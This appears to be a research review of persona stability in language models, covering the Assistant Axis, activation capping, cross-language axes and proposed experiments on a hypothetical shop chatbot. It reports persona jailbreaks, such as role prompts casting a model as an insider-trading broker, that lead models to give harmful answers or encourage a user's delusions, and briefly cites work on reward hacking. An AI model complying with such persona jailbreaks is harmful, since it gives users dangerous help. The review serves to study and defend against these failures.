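The results don't rule out real drift, because the user also responds to the model. If a model has already become mystical, the user may send more mystical messages, and those messages will predict the model's position. A better test would ask the same neutral question after a therapy-like conversation and after a coding one. If the projections matched, the earlier conversation would have no detectable lasting effect on this axis.

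In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a change of subject did bring Qwen's projection back to the assistant's range. The projection fell when they told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it recovered after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts, although it had consistently answered earlier ones.

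### Asking the same question after a long session

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed-question test on real coding sessions, but measured answers rather than activations. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it resembled the usual assistant.

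Of 23 models tested on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Asked the same final question each time, one model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but after the coding session it named Python as its favourite language.

The pattern still doesn't look much like gradual drift. The difference was often present at the earliest point tested and did not grow steadily as the session got longer. Shuffled text from the session and text from an unrelated session had similar effects. The models may have been responding to the kind of text in their context rather than to a particular history.

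The finding seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' result that coding keeps models near the assistant. But they measured projections while the models answered questions about code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked about the models' preferences and experiences. A model could sound like an ordinary assistant while fixing a bug and less like one when asked about its tastes.

### Does a low projection lead to harm?

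Lu and colleagues tested whether leaving the assistant's range makes harmful answers more likely. They combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless opening questions to start 2,750 conversations. They measured the projection of each opening answer, then continued each conversation with 440 harmful questions.

The projection had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variance. Models close to the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. For example, "angel" and "demon" were similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection therefore shows that the model has moved away from its usual persona, but not whether the new one is dangerous.

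### A floor for the projection

Activation capping, as explained earlier, raises a projection that is below a floor, τ, and leaves higher ones alone:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

For example, if the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the cap adds 3v. Ordinary steering with 3v would also raise a projection of 7 to 10, but the cap leaves it at 7.

Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several neighbouring layers to be useful. They tried different groups of layers and set candidate floors from the distribution of projections in 912,000 answers generated while mapping the personas. They report capping results only for Qwen and Llama.

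| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers tried | 4, 8 or 16 | 8, 16 or 24 |
| Layers chosen | 46–53 of 64 | 56–71 of 80 |
| Floors tried | 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | Same |
| Floor chosen | 25th percentile | 25th percentile |

The chosen floor was close to the default assistant's average projection. Ordinary answers vary around that average, so the cap probably changes many of their activations too. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes the method as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone. Small changes to the activations may indeed have little effect on the text.

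With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. These are relative reductions, so a model that originally gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts would still do so for 32% after a 60% reduction. That is far above the 0.5% to 4.5% found without a jailbreak, so the cap restores only part of the default assistant's safety.

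The researchers checked capabilities with 541 instruction-following problems from IFEval, 1,400 knowledge questions from MMLU Pro, 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K and 171 emotional-intelligence problems from EQ-Bench. They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved some scores. But they chose a setting by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They did not specify in advance how large a loss they would accept, and losses of a few points can go undetected in samples of this size.

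### What the cap leaves untested

The large reduction in harm comes from prompts that openly assign a harmful character, not from conversations in which the persona drifts. The evidence on drift is a few case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the cap on. Qwen no longer encouraged a user's delusions, and both models gently encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people. These improvements are important, but a real user would have responded to the new answers, which might have changed the rest of the conversation.

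Less harm also doesn't mean that the model stayed in character. In the insider-trading case, the capped Qwen was still willing to play the information broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The projection can't show whether the persona was stable either, because the cap itself keeps it high. Asking the capped models "Who are you?" after a long conversation would be a more direct test.

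Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and floor using the same jailbreak and benchmark scores that they report as results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Raj argues that researchers must fix the intervention before they evaluate steering, and many settings in Raj's own study failed when retested. The case studies provide some independent evidence, but we can't tell from them how much of the 60% would remain on new jailbreaks.

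In the appendices, Lu and colleagues test a cap along one other direction, the first component of the role vectors. It reduced harmful answers less than the cap along the Assistant Axis did in both models. They ran this test with different software, which lowered benchmark scores by 2% to 3% even in matched runs, so they compare the settings only in relative terms. This component is closely related to the Assistant Axis, so it can't serve as an unrelated control.

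They don't report testing a cap along a random direction or an unrelated trait's direction, so it's unclear how much of the reduction depends on the assistant direction and how much would follow from any similar restriction at eight or sixteen layers. A fair control would have to disturb the model as much as the real cap does, but a random direction with its floor at the same percentile might move activations much less. In Danilov and colleagues' steering tests, no random direction brought out the assistant. This makes it less likely that the reduction is unrelated to the assistant direction, but they used a much smaller model and did not test caps.

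### One axis or several?

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis in 31 languages, mainly using Qwen 3 32B. They used only 30 roles and 50 questions, yet their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the method is reproducible in English.

The axes in other languages often differed considerably from the English axis. Their cosine similarity with it averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains only part of this, because two separate Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886 with each other. Similarity to English tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web, though Chinese was an exception at 0.621. The researchers found the same trend in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, and no native speakers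 checked them.

The English floor did not transfer to other languages either. In Qwen, the default assistant's average projection was above the floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, usually by more in those with less text on the web. A shop that used the English cap for its Swahili-speaking customers would therefore alter the chatbot's ordinary state, not just unusual departures from it. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how this would affect the answers.

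They did test ordinary steering on a new set of harmful requests in nine languages, combined with a persona jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant reduced clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. This supports the link between the axis and persona jailbreaks on prompts Lu and colleagues had not used, though incoherent answers may account for part of the fall.

When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant, each language's own axis raised the harm rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. This is another example of different directions having similar effects, which weakens the case for treating the axis as the model's only assistant feature.

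Danilov and colleagues reached a similar view by studying the features of a sparse autoencoder. They built their own axis between the assistant and roleplay in Gemma-3-4B and found that several features moved the model along it. Part of this movement remained after they subtracted the amount expected from each feature's overlap with the axis. Some of these features distinguish the assistant from a story's author. They use the axis only to measure movement and do not claim that it is the unique assistant direction.

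### Holding a persona over many turns

Later studies have adapted capping to other purposes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies it at layer 35 to every token of a model's written reasoning. It uses ceilings to limit unwanted content and floors to add references to the model's behavioural guidelines. A stricter threshold has a stronger effect but changes more of the reasoning, the same trade-off Lu and colleagues faced.

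*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a floor for the cosine similarity between activations and a direction for coherent English. The researchers measured this similarity while the model described a concept and while it acted the concept out, then placed the floor midway between the tails of the two distributions. Choosing the floor from activations rather than by comparing final scores could reduce the selection problem in a persona study.

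Using a fixed floor also assumes that the same projection suits every question. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) instead trains a model's internal persona state to match the correct in-character answer at each turn and to differ from incorrect ones. The target therefore changes with the question, but the method needs examples of correct answers.

A model's behaviour can change over a conversation even when the steering stays constant. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts (not personas) in 20-turn conversations. They chose the settings on the first turn and measured how often an answer was both fluent and on-concept. With a difference-of-means vector, the rate fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. The model reuses stored intermediate results from earlier turns, so steering on those turns can also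 affect later answers. A system prompt worked much better, but its rate also fell, from 91% to 71%.

Averaging scores over a conversation can hide such changes. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Qwen3-14B expressed strong values in its first answer even without steering, then moved towards a milder position in line with the user's influence. When the researchers pushed the model and the simulated user in opposite directions, the model's answers could favour its assigned values on average but shift substantially from turn to turn. A study of stability therefore has to report scores for each turn.

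Ding and colleagues restored the usual assistant persona without changing any activations, by inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected kind of answer. This worked in nearly all the models they measured, with no detectable decline over the periods tested. But control exchanges suggested that much of the effect came from a general reset of the model's tone rather than from the identity reminder.

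## What else could explain a persona that stays stable?

Suppose the shop's chatbot answers 20 questions in a row with a formality score of 80, and its projection onto the formality vector stays at 7 throughout (invented numbers). This doesn't show that the feature keeps the style steady, because anything else that stayed constant, such as the number of layers in the model, would match the steady style equally well. The correlation between the two series is also undefined, since it divides their covariance by the product of their standard deviations, which gives 0/0 when neither series varies.

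A cap doesn't solve this problem, because the persona might have stayed the same without it. To learn whether the feature affects the persona, the experimenter has to change the feature's value and keep everything else the same.

Danilov and colleagues give an example of a steady feature that is hard to interpret. In Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, they tracked the feature for Immersive Simulation Mode, the in-character state mentioned earlier, through ten-turn conversations. Another model played the user and kept up either an emotional or a neutral tone. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was high from the first reply onward. Llama's started at zero, reached the level typical of roleplay by the fourth turn and then levelled off. In the neutral conversations, both features stayed close to zero.

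Measurements starting at turn five would show a stable feature in both models. But the simulated user's tone was also stable, so the feature may have followed the text. Llama also kept repeating safety refusals in three of the 12 emotional conversations, so the behaviour didn't always follow the feature.

### Instructions the model can still read

A system prompt stays in the *context*, the text that a model processes before each reply. At turn 20, the context still includes "You are a formal assistant", and that sentence may be enough to keep the chatbot formal.

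Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied what happens when a persona description drops out of the prompt. An always-on personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had begun to speak of Paul as someone else. The software supplied Paul's description only on the first turn of a session, so later turns included the conversation but not the description. In a reconstruction, each session went through 1 to 15 automated check-ins before a human message arrived. The agent failed to stay in the persona, for example by treating Paul as a third party, in 37 of 40 sessions without the description and in none of the 20 sessions that had it at every turn. Restoring the description restored the persona within the same conversation in all five attempts.

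A model can also follow an instruction less over time, even when it can still read it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different instructions. At each round, they swapped the latest message for a test question, and a program scored the answer, for example by checking whether it was in French. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less and gradually adopted the other chatbot's. In an attention head of the 7B model, they also found that attention to the system prompt fell sharply between turns but hardly at all within a turn. They note that this shows only that the two declines occur together.

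Newer models also drift from their personas. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of over 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, the models played the characters less faithfully, and their personality scores moved towards the scores they had with no persona. This happened faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they interviewed the character. The longest conversations filled at most about three quarters of each model's context window, so the instructions were still in context.

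*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested whether repeating the instructions reduces drift. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. Their average score on a symptom scale from 0 to 54 fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full description at intervals slowed the later part of this decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Corrections written for the behaviours that had drifted slowed it by 87%. However, the model that wrote those corrections was given scores on the same 18 items used to measure the outcome, which may have helped it tailor the corrections to those items.

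None of these studies measured a persona feature, so the instruction could still work through one. Two more experiments would help separate the possibilities. In the first, the experimenter deletes the instruction but holds the feature at its old value. If the chatbot turns casual anyway, the feature wasn't enough to keep it formal. In the second, the experimenter keeps the instruction but lowers the feature. If the chatbot turns casual, the instruction's effect depends at least partly on the feature.

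### Imitation of earlier replies

The context also contains the model's earlier answers. After ten formal answers, an eleventh is a natural continuation, even if the instruction to be formal is no longer in the context.

In Fraile Navarro's experiments, for example, the conversation could maintain the Paul persona for at least one more reply after the description disappeared. None of 20 sessions lost the persona when a persona-rich exchange with a person came before the description disappeared, but all ten sessions lost it when a single automated check-in replaced that exchange. The exchanges differed in both content and who was writing, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

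A model can keep habits that nobody asked for by imitating its own earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that errors and stylistic quirks spread from one reply to the next. In one real conversation, a user asked for code using one method and later a different one, and the model copied a setting from the first program into the second, where it caused a bug. When the researchers replaced earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, the median length of new answers fell by roughly 25% across four models. This may be because the models were no longer repeating old material, or because they were imitating the short summaries.

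Earlier replies can also help keep a persona stable. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, reports that good replies can preserve easily forgotten constraints by restating them, while a model's own flawed replies can make later ones worse. A chatbot may likewise stay formal because its earlier replies repeat phrases such as "in accordance with our policy".

To measure such effects, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed recorded user messages and changed only the model's earlier replies, replacing each with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations with five models, task scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Effects on some tasks were much larger and went in both directions, with a gain of 0.223 on choosing function calls and a loss of 0.133 on writing code. These results show that earlier replies affect task performance,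 but they don't measure how much those replies affect a persona.

One of the study's controls would be just as useful in a persona study. It repeats "Acknowledged" until the replacement has as many words as the original reply, to check whether the effect comes from shortening the conversation. On 264 conversations, short and long replacements raised scores by almost the same amount (0.069 and 0.068).

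The second control regenerates the later replies without editing anything, because a model may answer differently the second time. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing one earlier reply raised the final score by 0.085 more than this unedited replay did. The effect of an edit also varied between runs, even with the sampling temperature at zero. When the researchers ran 60 of the edits with the largest effects two more times, only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) all three times.

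The equivalent experiment for the shop's chatbot would be to rewrite its earlier answers in a casual style while leaving the customer's messages, the return policy and the value of the formality feature unchanged. If the next answer is casual, the feature was not what kept the chatbot formal.

### Several features carrying one persona

The measured feature may be only one of several that keep the persona stable. When an experimenter removes one feature, others can compensate, and this redundancy also complicates a test that holds one feature steady. Suppose formality depends on the sum of two features, each with a value of 5 (invented numbers). If the experimenter holds the first at 5 but the second falls to 1, the persona still becomes less formal. If neither falls, the persona stays stable, and someone who measured only the first would wrongly attribute the stability to that feature alone.

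Danilov and colleagues linked Immersive Simulation Mode to two features at layer 9 of Gemma and followed one of them through the conversations. That feature was active in at least 97.5% of Gemma's answers as a janitor, a robot or a dog, but in only 45% of its answers as Jane, an English teacher. The other feature was active in 98.3% of Jane's answers. Jane is also the character most like the ordinary assistant, so playing her may require less immersion. Subtracting both features at once had the strongest effect.

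An experimenter can look for other features that carry the persona by holding the known feature fixed while giving the model text that tends to break character. If the persona changes anyway, they can look for other directions whose projections changed with it and steer along each one. A direction that restores the persona while the first feature stays fixed is a good candidate, though steering along it may produce the persona through a different mechanism from the one the model normally uses.

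### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model may also return to its usual behaviour after being disturbed. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this with topics rather than personas. They asked models to explain everyday subjects and steered every token of the answer with an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation while the steering was still on.

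The researchers call this *endogenous steering resistance*. They counted it only when the model openly restarted and the last attempt scored higher than the first. This happened in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers from Llama-3.3-70B and in fewer than 1% of those from each of four smaller models. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The count leaves out recoveries without a phrase such as "wait", so the true rate could be higher.

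The model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its own activations, or just because the text it has already written is off topic. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to the same model with steering turned off. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering made recovery harder.

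They also tested whether the new text keeps the answer on topic after a restart. In all three conditions below, the steering stayed on while the model wrote, and the scores measure relevance.

| Text before the steered continuation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text explained about half of the improvement after a restart. The rest could come from an internal mechanism or from the wording of the correction. The comparison also favours natural restarts, because they were defined as cases in which the later attempt scored higher.

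Some evidence suggests that internal features contribute to self-correction. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. Removing random features that were about as active did not reduce the rate of successful restarts.

A persona study can be misleading when the model departs from its usual style and then returns to it. If the experimenter lowers the formality feature and the answer ends formally, the feature may look irrelevant even though the first two sentences were casual. If the experimenter holds the feature steady and the chatbot returns to its formal style after a rude message, the experimenter may conclude that the feature caused the return when the text of the conversation did. Scoring each sentence separately would show whether the style changed and came back. The experimenter should also test whether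 the unsteered model returns to a formal style after the same casual opening.

### A score that misses the change

A persona can look stable because the score has reached its maximum. Suppose a judge gives

score = min(100, strength of the persona)

and the strength falls from 140 to 110 over a conversation (invented numbers). The score stays at 100, although the persona has lost more than a fifth of its strength. A score at the bottom of its scale has the same problem. One remedy is to use harder questions, on which the persona starts near the middle of the scale. Another is to show a judge an early and a late answer to the same question, in random order, and ask which is more in character.

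Rating the wrong behaviour can also hide a change. In Fraile Navarro's study, removing the name "Paul" from the user's greeting made the visible failures disappear. In ten sessions without the persona description, the model never treated Paul as someone else, and the conversations seemed healthy. But when asked directly who it was, the model identified as Claude in all ten.

The same happened after apparent recoveries. When the user contradicted an agent that had stopped speaking as Paul, 13 of 37 sessions returned to normal conversation. In a larger test of recovered sessions, the user then asked, "who am I talking to right now?" The agent answered as Paul in only 1 of 18 sessions, compared with 17 of 17 sessions that still had the description.

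Those counts depend on the coding scheme, which Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed. One earlier version counted only answers that claimed to be Paul without mentioning the underlying model. Even the intact agents mentioned the model, so both groups scored zero. The final version records whether the agent speaks as Paul or as Claude.

Direct questions can also miss a change, because models can stay in character when asked about the persona while their spontaneous behaviour drifts, as Leins and colleagues note. A stability test therefore needs both direct questions and ordinary conversation. A judge designed to detect subtler changes does not always help. McKenzie and colleagues tried one meant to catch gradual recoveries, but on its top-scoring samples its scores averaged 8.2 while people's averaged 3.3, so they left it out of their results.

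### A clamp that makes every answer bland

Holding a feature in place may make answers consistent by removing their character. If every answer is short, polite and neutral, the scores will vary little and few answers will be harmful. Someone who measures only consistency or safety could mistake this for a stable persona.

In *Persistent Personas?*, models with a persona at first complied with more unsafe requests than the same models without one. As the conversations went on, they refused more of these requests and came to resemble the models without a persona. So harmful answers can become less frequent as a model loses its persona.

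Steering towards the assistant can also flatten a character. When Danilov and colleagues subtracted the two immersion features, Gemma's characters became much simpler, and its answers often began with the assistant's usual preamble. Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to steer base models, which have not had chat training, towards the assistant while the models completed sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Gemma 2 27B then mentioned traits such as "energetic" and "outgoing" less often, and Llama 3.1 70B mentioned "creative" and "curious" less often. Lu and colleagues included the emotional-intelligence test in their evaluation of capping because they suspected that capping might weaken soft skills, but a model could pass that test and still write duller characters.

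A test with several personas would reveal blandness. The experimenter could apply the same clamp to a formal clerk, a cheerful clerk and a sarcastic one, then ask people to match each answer to its persona. If the three personas are equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time. If accuracy falls from 90% without the clamp to 40% with it (invented numbers), the clamp has removed most of what distinguished the personas. Clamping an unrelated direction would again serve as the control.

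### A direction that changes meaning after training

A claim that a persona is stable may also compare two versions of a model. Suppose the shop's supplier trains the chatbot further, and its average projection onto the old formality vector is still 7. If the vector no longer represents formality in the new version, the matching average doesn't show that the formality feature is unchanged.

The Assistant Axis seems to have changed meaning in this way. Lu and colleagues computed it in the chat versions of the two models, then used it to steer the base versions. Steering towards the assistant made the base models describe more people in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly builds on helpful human characters from pretraining and acquires further associations, such as being an AI, during later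 training. The base models had to complete sentences instead of answering questions, so part of the difference could come from the test.

Drake and Eberstadt found that whether fine-tuning appears to move a model's activations towards or away from a persona can depend on the texts used to measure it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Training LoRA adapters produced 3.4% misaligned answers, and full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, produced 0.3%. On their original set of test texts, LoRA training of the chat model moved its activations towards the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away. On an independent set, both methods moved the activations away, and full fine-tuning moved them further. A projection that stays at 7 on one set of texts might therefore change on another.

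To check whether the old vector still controls formality, researchers can extract a new vector from the new version of the model and steer both versions with both vectors at several strengths. If only the new vector makes the new version more formal, the model now represents formality differently, and the steady projection onto the old vector no longer measures it.

### Crossing the text with the feature

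Fading instructions and imitation of earlier replies both affect the persona through the text. The experimenter can separate their effect from the feature's by changing the text and the feature independently. For the shop's chatbot, which plays a formal clerk, the experiment has four steps.

1. Save the conversation at an early point, such as turn 2, and at a late one, such as turn 20.
2. Add the same new customer question to both, and record the average projection onto the formality vector while the model answers.
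3. Have the model answer after each text twice, once with the projection set to its early average and once with it set to its late average.
4. Have a judge who doesn't know the condition score how far each answer is in character, and average over many conversations and questions.

In step 3, the experimenter has to set the projection in all four conditions, including those in which text and value already match. Otherwise, any damage from fixing the projection would affect only the mismatched conditions. Suppose the average scores are as follows (invented numbers):

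| | Early feature value | Late feature value |
|---|---|---|
| Early text | 90 | 80 |
| Late text | 55 | 50 |

From the early condition to the late one, the score falls by 40 points. Changing the feature first costs 10 points, and changing the text then costs another 30. In the other order, the text costs 35 and the feature costs 5:

40 = (90 − 80) + (80 − 50) = 10 + 30

40 = (90 − 55) + (55 − 50) = 35 + 5

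The feature therefore accounts for 5 to 10 of the 40 points lost, and the text accounts for the remaining 30 to 35. These are ranges because the feature has a larger effect after the early text than after the late text. Restoring the feature at turn 20 would recover only 5 points.

Someone who measured only the top-left and bottom-right conditions would see the feature and the persona decline together and might attribute all 40 points to the feature. The same design works when the persona has not declined, but the experimenter replaces the late text and value with ones that should disrupt the persona, such as casual replies and the average projection for casual answers.

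The result applies only to this one feature. If other features also carry formality, changing the text changes them too, and the table's figure for the text includes their effect. The experimenter can test a group of features together to see how much of the 30 to 35 points they explain.

### Why the text has to stay fixed

Holding the feature at its early value from the start of a 20-turn conversation would change the text as well as the feature, because each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next. By turn 20, the steered and unsteered conversations may have little in common.

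Small effects can build up this way. Suppose the feature adds d points of formality to each reply, and each reply also inherits a share a of the previous reply's extra formality:

extra formality now = d + a × extra formality in the previous reply

Suppose the feature directly adds d = 5 points of formality to each reply, and imitation carries over a fraction a = 0.8 of the previous reply's extra formality. The extra formality is then 5 points in the first reply, 9 in the second and 12.2 in the third, and it approaches d/(1 − a) = 25. The feature would eventually appear to have an effect of 25 points, but 20 of those would come from imitation.

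Those 25 points are the *total* effect, which still matters to a shop that wants to know what steering will do over a whole conversation. The experiment with fixed text measures the *direct* effect on a single reply. The late text may be casual because the feature was low when the model wrote it, so a small direct effect at turn 20 doesn't show that the feature was unimportant earlier. To measure the total effect, the experimenter has to run whole conversations with and without the intervention.

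Customers' reactions complicate this further. Li and colleagues removed this source of variation by replaying recorded customer messages when they edited earlier replies. However, this method leaves out any effect that occurs through customers' reactions, and some replayed messages may no longer fit the replies before them.

### Can the test detect instability?

If all four conditions in the experiment scored 90, the persona might be very stable, the judge might be unable to detect the difference, or the intervention might not have worked. A *positive control* helps distinguish these possibilities by deliberately causing the instability that the test should detect.

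Fraile Navarro's comparison of sessions with and without the persona description checks whether the test can detect failures. The test found no failures in 20 sessions with the description, which would mean little by itself, but it found failures in 37 of 40 sessions without it. The coding scheme that gave zero for both groups failed this check. Even with a sensitive test, no failures in 20 sessions is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

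Another option is to reproduce a known result with the same setup. Drake and Eberstadt did this when they replicated a published insecure-code experiment. Their misalignment rate had a 95% confidence interval of 4.3% to 10.1%, which included the published rate of 4.7%. On their own stricter scoring, 16 of 400 answers from the insecure-code model were misaligned, compared with none of 400 from a model trained on secure code. If they had found no misalignment in the insecure-code model, low rates in their other models would have meant little.

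The experiment on the shop's chatbot needs a positive control for the text and another for the feature. For the text, the experimenter can replace the system prompt with a casual one and rewrite the last few replies. For the feature, they can set the projection to its average for casual answers, after confirming on other questions that this makes the chatbot less formal. If neither change moves the score, the experiment can't support a claim of stability.

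The deliberate change should also be about as small as the smallest change that matters. A judge who notices when a formal clerk starts talking like a pirate may still miss a 5-point drop. To create a drop that small, the experimenter could mix formal and casual answers in known proportions. If formal answers average 90 and casual ones 40, a set with one casual answer in ten should average 85. If the test can't reliably distinguish that set from one with only formal answers, it can't show that the persona stayed within 5 points of its starting score.
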